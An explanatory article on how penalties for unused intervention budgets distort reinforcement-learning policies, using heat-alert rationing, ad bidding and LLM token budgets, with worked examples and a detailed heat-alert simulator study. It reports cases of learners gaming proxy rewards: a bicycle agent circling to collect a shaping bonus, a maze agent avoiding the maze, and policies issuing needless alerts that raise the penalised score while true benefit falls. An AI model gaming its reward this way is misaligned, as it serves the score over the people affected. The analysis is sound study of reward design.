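# Penalties for unused intervention budgets and their effect on learned policies

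## What is an intervention budget, and why punish a policy for not using it?

An intervention budget is a fixed supply of expensive or limited actions that a decision-maker can take over a set period. Health agencies ration alerts, clinics ration outreach calls, advertisers give each campaign a sum of money, and companies that run language models cap the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may use to think about a question. In some of these settings, a learned rule decides when to spend and when to hold back. Some designers train that rule with an unused-budget penalty, which lowers its score according to how much of the budget is left at the end. They have decent reasons for this, but the penalty rewards spending whether or not anyone needs it, so the rule may learn to spend even when doing so has no benefit.

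### Rationing heat alerts

An agency might be allowed to issue at most ten heat alerts in one county between May and September. An alert tells residents to drink more water and avoid exertion, and it prompts local services to open cooling centres. The agency limits the number because people stop heeding alerts that come too often and local services run short of resources. Every morning, someone has to decide whether to use one of the remaining alerts that day, without knowing how hot August will be.

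Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator of this decision from US weather, alert and hospital records. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent (the decision-maker) that takes actions in an environment (the outside system it deals with) and receives rewards, numbers that score the immediate consequences. In the heat-alert simulator, the action is whether to issue an alert today. The state is what the agent observes before acting: how hot the day is for the county and compared with the last three days, the day of the summer, whether it is a weekend, how many alerts went out in the past two weeks, whether one went out yesterday, and how many remain. A policy is the rule that chooses an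 action based on the state. An episode is one summer of 152 days.

The agent learns to raise the return, which is the total reward over the episode. Many systems discount later rewards, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a hospital admission prevented 90 days from now counts about 40% as much as one prevented today. That is a poor fit for public health, and Considine and colleagues got their best results with γ = 1, which means no discounting. The system in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) tunes advertising bids with γ = 0, so training scores each day's settings only on that day's outcome.

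The limit of ten alerts can be a hard cap, where the environment blocks any alert after the tenth. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by removing, at every step, any action that would exceed the remaining budget. The agent then cannot go over budget, so the reward needs no term to discourage it.

The state has to include the remaining budget because the right action depends on it. On a hot day in early July, an alert may be worthwhile if eight remain but not if only one does. Standard algorithms also assume that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, and this assumption fails if the state omits the remaining budget.

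A hard cap limits how many alerts a policy can issue but sets no minimum. A policy that issues three of its ten allowed alerts complies with the cap, and if only three days were dangerous, it has done exactly what the agency wanted.

The program doesn't contain the agency's true objective, though. It contains a coded reward that the designer hopes is a good enough substitute. The two can differ widely even in careful work, as the heat-alert study shows. The true objective there is presumably to reduce illness and death from heat across the whole population, but the coded reward is a statistical model's estimate of hospital admissions for a handful of conditions, such as septicaemia and complications of diabetes, among people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for those over 65. The reward leaves out heat stroke because earlier work had found more heat-stroke admissions on alert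 days, possibly because alerts lead people to recognise their symptoms and seek care.

An agent optimises its reward, which is a proxy for what the designer wants. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent meant to cross a maze quickly. If the designer specifies the reward badly, the agent may avoid the maze altogether, since that takes the least time. Any term the designer adds to a reward, including a penalty for unused budget, can create a mismatch like this between the reward and the designer's goal.

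### The penalty and its forms

Let B be the budget, U the amount used by the end of the episode, and L the penalty rate, the number of points lost for each unit left over. Designers can then add to the return any of four main terms:

- Linear: −L(B − U). Every unused unit costs L.
- Two-sided: −L|B − U|. Every unit of deviation from B costs L, above or below.
- Conditional: −L(B − U) if the task failed, and nothing if it succeeded.
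- Threshold: −L × max(0, θB − U), where θ is a set share such as 0.8. Use below that share costs L per missing unit, and use above it costs nothing. Some designers might prefer a flat fine for any shortfall.

Under a hard cap, U can never exceed B, so the linear and two-sided penalties are identical. Without a cap, the linear penalty rewards the policy for exceeding the budget, because B − U becomes negative. With B = 10, L = 1 and U = 12, the two-sided penalty subtracts 2 points, while the linear penalty adds 2.

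Multiplying out the linear form gives −LB + LU. No action can change the first term, so penalizing a policy L for each unit it leaves has the same effect on learning as rewarding it L for each unit it uses. Systems that reward spending are therefore closely related to systems that punish saving, and evidence about one is relevant to the other.

The Pinterest bidding system is another related case. Zhou and colleagues gave it two objectives, spending the campaign's allotted budget and keeping the cost per click low. The system ranks its options by predicted budget use minus β(d) times predicted cost per click, where d is the number of days the campaign has left. Early in a campaign, unspent money rolls over to the next day, so the system can look for cheap clicks. The weight β(d) shrinks as d approaches zero, so spending the budget counts for more near the end. Although no term is called a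 penalty, the pressure to use the budget rises towards the deadline.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty in the strict sense. It describes a controller trained to steer a language model's reasoning within a token budget. Write b for the fraction of the budget remaining when thinking stops, negative if the model ran over. A right answer earns 1, or 1 + αb if b is negative. A wrong answer earns −α|b|, with α between 0 and 1. In the notation above, this is a conditional, two-sided penalty with L = α/B. Stopping after a quarter of the budget therefore loses 0.75α if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right. Xia and colleagues waive the penalty when thinking stops within 10 per cent of the budget on either side.

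### Why designers add it

Perhaps the best reason to penalize unused budget is that policies can collapse into doing nothing. Suppose an alert prevents 0.1 admissions on average, in a county where daily admissions vary with a standard deviation of 4. (The numbers are invented, but Considine and colleagues describe the local effects of heat alerts as small and easily confounded.) Separating that benefit from zero by two standard errors takes about 12,800 days with an alert and as many without. A learner with less data will often estimate the benefit at zero or below. If acting also lowers the reward by a small, certain amount, the learner stops acting and then collects no further evidence that acting helps. A penalty on unused budget keeps it acting and collecting that evidence. This account of inaction is plausible but does not hold everywhere. In the heat-alert simulator, the standard algorithms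 made the opposite error and spent their alerts too early in the summer.

Xia and colleagues had a more specific worry, that a plain penalty for exceeding the token budget encourages the controller to give up on hard questions. It can keep reasoning and risk the penalty, or stop at once and safely score zero. Penalizing wrong answers for unused budget removes that safe option. Limiting this penalty to wrong answers suits the purpose well because quick correct answers are not penalized.

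Some designers want to show that resources reach people. A health department that paid for 500 outreach calls and made 200 will have to explain the other 300, and it may struggle to justify them to a council by saying that a model had classed them as unnecessary. In advertising, budget use is a routine measure of quality. *HALO* (2025), which presents a bidding method, reports spending around 99 per cent of the budget at every budget size and counts this as near-perfect utilisation. An advertiser who set aside money to reach customers might well agree, but the figure alone does not show what the last few per cent of spending achieved.

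A penalty for unused budget can also make comparisons fairer. Considine and colleagues set each county's budget for each summer to the number of alerts that the US National Weather Service had issued there, so the service's own record uses exactly B. If a learned policy issued fewer alerts and did worse, one could not tell whether it had picked bad days or too few days. Making both issue the same number of alerts isolates the choice of days, and a penalty is one way to do that. Considine and colleagues did not use one. Their reward consists of the hospital term alone, and they enforced only the upper limit.

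Finally, a contract may require that the budget be used. The Californian utility PG&E offers businesses a discount on summer electricity in exchange for a surcharge on certain hot afternoons, and it promises between nine and 15 of these event days a year on its *Peak Day Pricing (PDP)* page. PG&E (2010) gave customers the same range in a letter. A forecast of 96 °F usually triggers an event, but the utility reserves the right to call one on a cooler day to reach the minimum of nine. According to its published list, it called exactly nine events in six of the 13 years from 2013 to 2025. This is consistent with the minimum sometimes forcing an extra event, although the dates cannot show that any particular event was unnecessary.

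No learned policy makes these decisions, as far as PG&E discloses, and nobody subtracts points from a score. But a designer who wanted to automate them would have to build the floor into the program, and a threshold penalty with B = 15 and θ = 0.6 would be an obvious way to do it.

### Two charges that push towards less use

People easily mistake the unused-budget penalty for two other terms that also mention budgets and also subtract points.

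The simplest penalty for overspending is −L × max(0, U − B), which is zero until the budget runs out and grows from there. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sorts the rewards for budget-limited language-model agents into four groups: mechanisms that act at the limit itself, pressure to spend less before the limit, penalties that grow with the overspend, and learned penalties that rise the more often a policy exceeds a given budget. All four discourage spending or overspending, and none penalizes unused budget. This suggests that such a penalty is far from the usual practice in that field, where the common worry is agents that use too much.

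The other is a charge per intervention, −cU, which applies from the first unit. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on a strictly positive cost for every action other than doing nothing, with transaction fees and mechanical wear as examples. The aim is a policy that acts only where the gain exceeds the cost. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the charge proportional to the reward. Using one policy lever halves the reward for that step, and using two cuts it to a quarter, so that the agent takes as few decisions as possible. The study describes these coefficients as arbitrary.

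A charge per intervention is linear, like the linear unused-budget penalty, but has the opposite sign. A reward with both terms gives the policy a net L − c for each unit used, so the terms cancel out if L equals c. A designer can end up with both by adding a charge to curb overuse, finding that the policy now intervenes too little, and adding an unused-budget penalty to correct that. Lowering the charge would have had the same effect on what the policy learns.

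Whether a penalty for unused budget does any harm depends on how the budget compares with the need. A budget is binding when there are more worthwhile uses than units, and slack when there are fewer. The same budget can be binding one year and slack the next. In the 30 counties where Considine and colleagues trained their policies, the number of days per summer in the hottest tenth of the county's own record ranged from none to 46, with a median of 14. If those are roughly the days that deserve an alert, an agency with ten alerts runs short in most summers, and a good policy would use all ten with or without a penalty. In a summer with no such days, the penalty would push the policy to warn people about ordinary weather.

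## How does the penalty change which policy is best?

Without discounting, a linear penalty of L per unused unit works like a reward of L per unit used, and writing it out step by step shows what that does to each decision. Let aₜ be 1 if the policy intervenes at step t and 0 if it holds back, and let rₜ be the reward that the true objective would give at that step. Total use U is the sum of the aₜ, so the return with the penalty is

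Σ rₜ − L(B − U) = −LB + Σ (rₜ + L·aₜ)

Only the sum on the right depends on the policy. The designer subtracts points for leftover units once, at the end, but the best policy is the same as if each intervention earned a subsidy of L instead.

The penalty does no harm if the budget is a hard cap and the best policy for the true objective always spends all of it. That policy incurs no penalty, so it keeps its full true return. No other policy can overtake it, because under a hard cap the penalty never adds to any policy's score.

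When the budget is slack, however, enough units remain to cover every later opportunity, so holding one back saves nothing for the future. Intervening is then worthwhile under the true objective only if it does some good, but the penalised reward also makes it worthwhile to intervene when the harm is less than L.

The same reasoning limits how much damage the penalty can do. Write J for a policy's average true return and J_L for its average return with the penalty. Let π* be the best policy for the true objective, π_L the best policy under the penalty, and R the average number of units that π* leaves unused. Then

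J(π_L) ≥ J_L(π_L) ≥ J_L(π*) = J(π*) − L·R

The first step holds because the penalty only subtracts from the return, and the second because π_L has the highest penalized return. Adding the penalty therefore lowers the true return by at most L·R. A designer who can estimate how much of the budget a good policy would leave unused can calculate this bound before training.

### What one more unit is worth

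Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Let V(x) be the highest total that a policy can expect from the next step onwards if x units remain. Using a unit now leaves x − 1, which reduces that expected total by V(x) − V(x − 1). The best policy therefore acts when the immediate benefit exceeds this reduction.

Yu (2019), in *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization*, applies the rule to a firm, such as an airline or a hotel, that must accept or refuse booking requests as they arrive. The firm accepts a request only if the revenue exceeds the opportunity cost of the capacity it would use. Capacity still unsold at the end is worth nothing. Yu simulated four such businesses and compared several rules with an established approximation method. Accepting every request in order of arrival, which ignores opportunity cost, earned 10 per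 cent less than that method in one case and 27 to 33 per cent less in the other three, even though every sale brought in money.

An unused-budget penalty changes one number in this calculation, the value of x units left over when the episode ends, from zero to −Lx. On the last day, the opportunity cost of a unit is therefore −Lx + L(x − 1) = −L. Earlier, it can be higher because the unit may still be useful. It can't go below −L, since the worst that can happen to an extra unit is to go unused and incur the penalty L. Under the true objective with a hard cap, the opportunity cost never falls below zero because an extra unit is at worst useless.

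Giving leftover resources a value is reasonable when they bring a real gain or loss, but a penalty for a loss that nobody suffers distorts the policy. Kleywegt and Papastavrou (1998) studied a general problem in which requests for a limited resource arrive at random, and their model includes a final reward that may depend on how much of the resource remains. This reward would be positive for a shop that can resell its stock and negative for a laboratory that has to pay for chemical disposal. Similarly, if an agency really lost L for every alert it failed to issue, −Lx would belong in the true objective, and it would be correct for the policy to use alerts to avoid that loss.

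The penalty can also undermine methods designed to make a policy act selectively. The method of Mguni and colleagues acts only when the value of acting now, minus the cost of acting, exceeds the value of waiting. Their analysis relies on that cost being positive, but an unused-budget penalty with L above the cost makes the effective cost negative.

### The five-day alert example

For example, an agency might be allowed at most three alerts in five days. Each day is hot with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the policy can use today's weather but not tomorrow's. An alert gains 3 points on a hot day and loses 1 on a mild day, since a needless warning uses up staff time and public patience. The penalty rate L is 2. On average only one of the five days is hot, and in 94 per cent of such periods the agency has more alerts than hot days.

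| Policy | Alerts issued, on average | True return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on hot days only | 0.99 | 2.98 | −1.04 |
| Best policy under the penalty | 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Alert on the first three days regardless | 3 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0 | −6 |

The first row is calculated from the distribution of hot days. A period has one hot day on average, but the cap blocks a few alerts in the rare periods with four or five, so the policy issues an average of 0.993 alerts and receives a reward of three times that, 2.979. The 2.007 unused alerts incur a penalty of 4.014, which lowers the score to −1.035.

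The best policy under the penalty has to issue three alerts in five days, so it can skip two days. It alerts on every hot day while it has alerts left, skips the first two mild days, and alerts on every day after that until the budget is gone. This catches the same number of hot days as the policy in the first row. The entire loss comes from the needless alerts, which average 2.007 at 1 point each and cancel about two thirds of the benefit.

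In about 33 per cent of periods, no day is hot. The next table shows what the penalised policy does in one of these periods. A mild-day alert has a benefit of −1, so the policy issues one whenever the opportunity cost is below −1.

| Day | Alerts left | Opportunity cost, true objective | Opportunity cost with the penalty | What the penalised policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | −0.89 | waits |
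| 2 | 3 | 0.02 | −0.97 | waits |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | alerts |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | alerts |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | alerts |

On the first two days, waiting is slightly better because all three alerts might still be used on hot days. From day 3, the number of alerts left equals the number of days left, so waiting has no further advantage. The agency then issues alerts on three ordinary days in a row and scores −3 on the true objective, whereas issuing none would have scored 0. This spend-down occurs even without discounting.

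The best policy changes when the penalty rate L passes 1, the harm of a needless alert. Alerting only on hot days scores 2.979 − 2.007L, while the best policy that uses all three alerts scores 0.972 whatever L is, because it leaves none unused. The two scores are equal at L = 1. At 0.99 the penalty has no effect on the best policy, and at 1.01 the best policy issues an average of two needless alerts per period. Raising L further, to 2 or to 200, changes nothing because the policy already uses every alert. In practice the harm of a needless alert would vary from day to day, so raising L would gradually add alerts on more days. A designer who tries only two or three values could still see no effect at one and a large effect at the next.

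But a large enough L changes how the reward ranks other policies. When L is above about 1.78, alerting on the first three days regardless of the weather scores higher than alerting only on hot days. That is why the third row of the first table has a higher penalised score than the top row.

The other forms of the penalty give a weaker incentive to use the budget. Under a threshold penalty that requires only two of the three alerts, with L above 1, the best policy issues needless alerts only to reach two, and its average true return is 1.91. Under a conditional penalty, a unit that has no effect on success is worth L times the probability of failure. The size of the budget also matters, and a later section describes how varying it can test for this kind of waste.

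### Discounting pushes the waste towards the deadline

If the learner discounts later rewards, a penalty imposed on the last day weighs less in earlier decisions. With discount factor γ, a penalty of L on day T adds L·γ^(T−t) to the incentive to act on day t.

In the five-day example with L = 1.2 and γ = 0.9, the subsidy is 0.79 on day 1, then 0.87, 0.97, 1.08 and 1.20. A needless alert immediately lowers the reward by 1 point, so it is worthwhile only on days 4 and 5, when the subsidy exceeds 1. If no day is hot, the best policy under this reward sends no alerts for three days, sends one on each of the last two and leaves one unused. The policy's average true return, without discounting, is 1.48, about half of the 2.98 available.

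More generally, a needless intervention that does harm c is worth making only when fewer than ln(L/c) / ln(1/γ) steps remain. In a summer of 152 days with γ = 0.99, this condition holds for the last 19 days if L is 20 per cent above c, and for the last 69 if L is twice c. Someone who checked such a policy's alerts in June and July would find nothing wrong. At γ = 0, the value used in the Pinterest bidding system, an end-of-episode penalty would affect only the final day's choice.

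Discounting can also make the best policy depend on whether the designer punishes unused units or rewards used ones, which have the same best policy without discounting. If the designer gives a reward of L immediately for each intervention, the reward is L on every day, so a policy that discounts prefers to receive it sooner. Suppose the policy holds a unit that will certainly have no good use, and L exceeds the harm of wasting it. The policy will waste that unit late under an end-of-episode penalty and early under an immediate reward.

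### Why an imperfectly trained policy may spend early

Training often stops well short of the best policy, and the errors tend to go in a particular direction. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, trained an agent that adjusts how aggressively an advertiser bids, typically every 15 minutes through a day with a fixed budget. They used no discounting (γ = 1) and no unused-budget penalty, so their evidence concerns budgeted learning in general. When they rewarded the agent at each step for the value of the ad slots it had just won, it settled on poor policies that spent too fast.

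Wu and colleagues give two reasons why the agent learns to bid aggressively. The reward at each step doesn't reflect the budget, and early in training the agent's estimate of an action's long-run value depends mainly on the immediate reward, so aggressive bids get the highest estimates. The mistake is hard to correct later because an agent that has spent its money by noon gets no data on what the evening slots were worth.

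A subsidy strengthens this tendency if the designer adds it to the reward at each intervention. In the five-day example, an alert on a mild first day would then earn −1 + 2 = 1 point immediately. A learner that still values all future days at zero compares 1 with 0 and issues the alert. To prefer waiting, it has to learn that the unit is worth 1.11 points if kept, or 1.03 on day 2. Both values are only slightly above 1, and the weather makes individual returns vary by several points, so learning the difference may take many episodes.

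A penalty charged at the end of an episode can have the same result in a different way. Many learning methods credit the result of a whole episode to every action in it. With L at 2, episodes with more alerts mostly score higher, because the subsidy raises the value of an alert issued without looking at the weather from its true value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 to 1.8. The easiest thing to learn is to alert more often on every day. Under a cap of three alerts, a policy that learns only this will use them up on the first three days. This policy is in the third row of the table and has a true return of −0.60.

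A penalty that makes the best policy waste interventions at the end of an episode may make a half-trained policy waste them at the start. But early spending is weak evidence that the penalty is to blame, since standard algorithms also spent early in the heat-alert simulator without a penalty.

### A slack budget has a price of zero

This penalty is unusual compared with the shadow price, optimisation theory's standard way to value a constraint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the shadow price as the rate at which the best achievable value would improve if the constraint were loosened. Its example is minimising x² with x at least 1. The minimum is at x = 1 and the shadow price is 2, since relaxing the limit to 0.99 lowers the minimum value from 1 to about 0.98. If the limit were −1, the minimum would be at x = 0 and relaxing the limit would gain nothing, so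 the shadow price would be zero.

This illustrates a general result called complementary slackness. *KKT Conditions, First-Order and Second-Order Optimization, and Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves that, for problems with strong duality, the product of a constraint's Lagrange multiplier and its slack is zero at the optimum, so any constraint with slack there must have a multiplier of zero.

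For a budget, the constraint is U ≤ B, and the standard method maximises the true return minus λ(U − B), where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. Setting λ to −L gives the true return minus L(B − U), which is the unused-budget penalty. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a negative multiplier on the cap, which the theory never uses. The same expression results from a positive multiplier L on the opposite constraint, U ≥ B, which requires the policy to spend at least the whole budget. A designer who adds the penalty to a cap also adds a soft version of this minimum-spending constraint.

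In the example, alerts can only be added whole. Under the true objective, raising the cap from two alerts to three adds 0.17 points, and raising it from three to four would add 0.02, because a fourth alert helps only when at least four of the five days are hot. The penalty instead scores a policy as if each unspent alert did 2 points of damage.

### Does reward-shaping theory make the penalty safe?

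Designers often add extra rewards to help a learner, a practice called reward shaping, which they know can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe experiments from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point and collected the bonus on each lap.

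*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the potentials cancel out over any loop, so the agent gains no extra reward by going in circles. The paper proves that adding this term leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other kind of extra reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

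The theorem appears at first to cover the subsidy. If a state with x units left has potential −Lx and there is no discounting, an intervention takes x to x − 1 and raises the potential by L, while waiting leaves it unchanged. The extra reward is therefore L for acting and 0 for waiting, which is the subsidy derived above.

The end of the episode is where this fails. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, so nothing accumulates. The last state has no next transition, and its potential stays in the total. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the terms over an episode of N steps:

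shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The final potential Φ(s_N) can change how policies rank because the final state depends on what the policy did, while the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In the budget case with γ = 1, Φ(s_N) is −L(B − U), which is the unused-budget penalty. The guarantee holds only if this term is zero, which would remove the penalty the designer wanted.

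Grześ gives a small example of what can happen otherwise. An agent chooses between two final states, one worth 100 and one worth nothing. If the designer gives the good state a potential of 10 and the worthless one 1,000, the agent prefers the worthless one for any γ above 10/99. Grześ adds that the problem arises naturally when episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, as a heat season does, because whatever state the agent is in then becomes a final state.

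Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. In the budget case, the last step then adds L to the reward for each unit still unused, so every policy receives the same total subsidy, LB, and the subsidy no longer affects which policy is best. The section on replacements covers whether this corrected term is still useful during training.

Gradually lowering L during training is not necessarily a problem in itself. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee for potentials that stay fixed over time, but Grześ notes that changing potentials can also work under fairly mild conditions. However, if L still exceeds the harm of a needless intervention when training ends, needless interventions remain worthwhile.

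### Is the penalised reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a coded reward is a risky substitute for the true one. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if one policy in the set scores higher than another under one function and lower under the other. The five-day table contains two such policies. Alerting only on hot days scores 2.98 on the true objective, above the −0.60 for alerting on the first three days, but with the penalty it scores −1.04, below the other policy's unchanged −0.60.

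The label "hackable" is not very informative by itself, because it applies to nearly every imperfect reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition as the canonical one but calls it particularly strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The unused-budget penalty is therefore hackable in the five-day example at any L above zero, including values too low to change the best policy. At L = 0.5, for instance, alerting on hot days only is still best, but the penalised reward ranks alerting on the first three days (−0.60) above never alerting (−1.50), while the true objective ranks them the other way round. A designer who is worried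 about a policy that does nothing may even want this reversal.

Restricting the set of policies helps in theory. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is a substitute reward that is not hackable, not indifferent between the policies, and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem by slightly strengthening the condition on how the policies must differ.

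In the alert example, an L of 0.0001 is small enough for this kind of safety if policies may not choose at random. The five days' probabilities are all multiples of one fifth, so every average true return is a multiple of 1/3125. Two policies with different true returns are therefore at least 0.00032 apart, and the penalty changes that gap by at most 3L, or 0.0003, which is too little to reverse their order. But an L this small would also do little to stop a learner from collapsing into inaction, since a policy that never alerts would lose only 0.0003 points.

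A reversal matters most if training is likely to encounter it. Suppose a learner starts by never alerting, then learns to alert on hot days, and finally learns to use up its leftover alerts. With L at 2, its penalised score rises from −6 to −1.04 to 0.97, while its true return rises from 0 to 2.98 and then falls to 0.97. Skalse and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier experiments, where both rewards improved together until the true one suddenly collapsed. A team that watched only the penalised score would see steady progress and have no reason to stop at the middle stage.

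Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and that experiments are needed to find out whether it does. But when L is above 1, the error in the example's ranking reaches the top. The highest-ranked policy is wasteful, so a learner that optimises this reward perfectly gets about a third of the benefit it could have had.

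## What happens when policies ration health alerts, outreach and treatment?

A needless alert did harm in the five-day example, but in the heat-alert simulator that Considine and colleagues built, no alert can raise hospital admissions on the day it goes out. This limits what the simulator can show about a penalty for unused budget, and their reward does not include one. In their experiments, though, some policies ran out of alerts too early in the summer, and others issued almost none. These are the two failures that tempt designers to add such a penalty.

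### How the heat-alert simulator works

The simulator replays real weather from the summers of 2006 to 2016. It needs no weather model because alerts do not change the temperature. Eleven summers provide little training data, so Considine and colleagues also trained each county's policy on summers from other counties in the same climate zone.

A statistical model supplies the hospital admissions. They fitted it to Medicare records from 761 counties, and it gives the expected rate of admissions on any day as

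λ(1 − aτ)

where a is 1 if there is an alert and 0 if not, λ is the rate without an alert, and τ is the share of those admissions that an alert prevents. Both λ and τ vary with the heat and the time of summer. The fitted τ is also lower after recent alerts, which is evidence of alert fatigue.

The model keeps τ between 0 and 1, so an alert can only reduce that day's admissions. *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance for Public Health in the United States* (Considine, Nethery and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, explains that this limit helps make up for a weak signal. The whole model accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in admission rates.

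Considine and colleagues chose 30 counties where the National Weather Service had issued at least 75 alerts over the 11 years, favouring those where the estimated benefit of an alert varied most from day to day. They set each summer's budget to the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued, which ranged from 0 to 43 with a median of 8. They trained the policies on eight summers and tested them on 2007, 2011 and 2015, but had fitted the hospital model to all 11 summers, including those three.

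They tried four standard algorithms that choose between alerting and waiting in two different ways, and the difference mattered a great deal. DQN and QRDQN estimate the long-run value of each option and choose the higher one. TRPO and A2C learn a probability of alerting for each situation, then use that probability to decide at random.

### Running out of alerts too early

All four algorithms did worse than both the Weather Service and a policy that picked the same number of days at random. The table gives estimated admissions prevented per summer across the US, with negative numbers for policies that did worse.

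| Policy | Compared with the Weather Service | Compared with no alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Random days | −64 | 9,697 |
| DQN, any day | −502 | 8,989 |
| A2C, any day | −301 | 9,317 |
| Every hot day until the budget runs out | 143 | 9,747 |
| DQN, hot days only | 142 | 9,746 |
| A2C, hot days only | 222 | 9,902 |
| The hottest days, picked in hindsight | 113 | 9,603 |
| TRPO, hot days only, without random draws | −2,835 | 2 |
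| A2C, hot days only, without random draws | −3,888 | 807 |
| DQN, hot days only, with future weather | −9,317 | 0 |

Considine and colleagues took the median result across the 30 counties and scaled it up to the 49 million people on Medicare in 2011. They did this separately for each comparison, so the two columns do not differ by a fixed amount.

The algorithms struggled to save alerts for later in the summer. One reason may be that an untrained policy that alerts on half of all days, chosen at random, uses up ten alerts by about 20 May. It rarely has any left in July, so it collects little evidence of what a July alert is worth. This explanation is an inference from simple arithmetic, but it matches the one Wu and colleagues give for early spending in advertising.

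### Allowing alerts only on hot days

Considine and colleagues then allowed alerts only on days when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, exceeded a threshold percentile of the county's own record. For each county, they tried thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile and kept the one that performed best on validation data from other counties in the region.

With this restriction, all four algorithms beat the Weather Service. The restriction probably helped by slowing the early use of alerts. With a threshold at the 80th percentile, about 30 days qualify in an average summer. A policy that alerts on half of them at random needs about 20 qualifying days to use up ten alerts, which takes it well into the hot season.

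Most of the improvement required no learning. A fixed rule that issues an alert on every day above the threshold until the budget runs out prevented an estimated 143 admissions a year compared with the Weather Service. DQN learned to behave almost exactly like that rule. A2C did best, with 222. It issued alerts in shorter runs than the fixed rule, which probably reduced fatigue. That might also be why it did better than a policy that was given the whole summer's temperatures in advance and picked the hottest days, since hot days tend to come in runs.

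The gain is very small, however, at about 0.03 per cent of the admissions in the study. Over a whole summer, that equals 4 per cent of one day's admissions. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 491 more admissions to 1,131 fewer, so the learned policy could increase admissions. This interval covers uncertainty in the hospital model but not the uncertainty from having only a few summers of weather. A statistical test on the 30 counties' average results did favour A2C (p = 0.011), but it does not account for uncertainty in those averages.

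The result also weakened when Considine and colleagues trained A2C on data from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on the next three summers. The median improvement fell to a sixth of its earlier size and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). In 2016 the policy did slightly worse than the Weather Service. They call the 2016 result too pessimistic, since an agency would retrain its policy every year.

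### Policies that issued almost no alerts

A2C and TRPO normally decide whether to issue an alert by sampling from learned probabilities. An agency might well prefer a policy that always makes the same decision in the same weather, so Considine and colleagues also ran both policies deterministically, always taking the more probable action. This nearly eliminated alerts in some counties.

Suppose a policy alerts with probability 0.3 on each of 30 hot days, which gives nine alerts on average. A deterministic version that always takes the more probable action issues none, because waiting is more probable every day. Switching TRPO to deterministic decisions cut its median benefit over issuing no alerts from 9,897 admissions to 2. The alerts disappeared because of this switch, not because training had taught the policies that alerts were useless.

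Considine and colleagues suspect that the policies had too little data to learn properly about fatigue, and that drawing days at random compensated by breaking up runs of alerts.

Another policy stopped issuing alerts for a different reason. Considine and colleagues gave DQN perfect information about future weather, including the change in heat over each of the next ten days. The resulting policy did well in validation but issued no alerts in 29 of the 30 counties in the final test. The extra inputs had made the learning problem much larger, and the researchers suggest that their tuning did not fully compensate.

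Where no local criteria exist, the Weather Service recommends alerts at a heat index of 100 °F in northern states and 105 °F in southern ones. Following this simple rule also led to more admissions than the Weather Service's actual decisions, about 1,400 more a year, probably because some counties seldom get that hot and much of their budget went unused.

### Would a penalty have helped?

A penalty for unused alerts would not have stopped the policy from using them up early. A policy that issues its last alert in June has none left over, so it incurs no penalty. If the penalty were implemented as a reward for each alert issued, it could have made the problem worse, as in the five-day example.

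A penalty for unused budget might have prevented some of the inaction. A large enough penalty would probably have pushed the probability of alerting above one half, so that the deterministic versions of A2C and TRPO issued alerts again. But it would have raised that probability on ordinary days as well as dangerous ones. A simpler remedy was to sample the policies' actions at random, as in training, which restored the alerts without changing the reward.

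In the study's appendices, Considine and colleagues write that their reward model penalises policies that leave alerts unused. This penalty arises without a separate term, because an alert always prevents some admissions in the model and a policy that withholds one forgoes that benefit. The loss is that day's λτ, which is larger on days when alerts work better. An unused-budget penalty instead subtracts the same L for every leftover alert.

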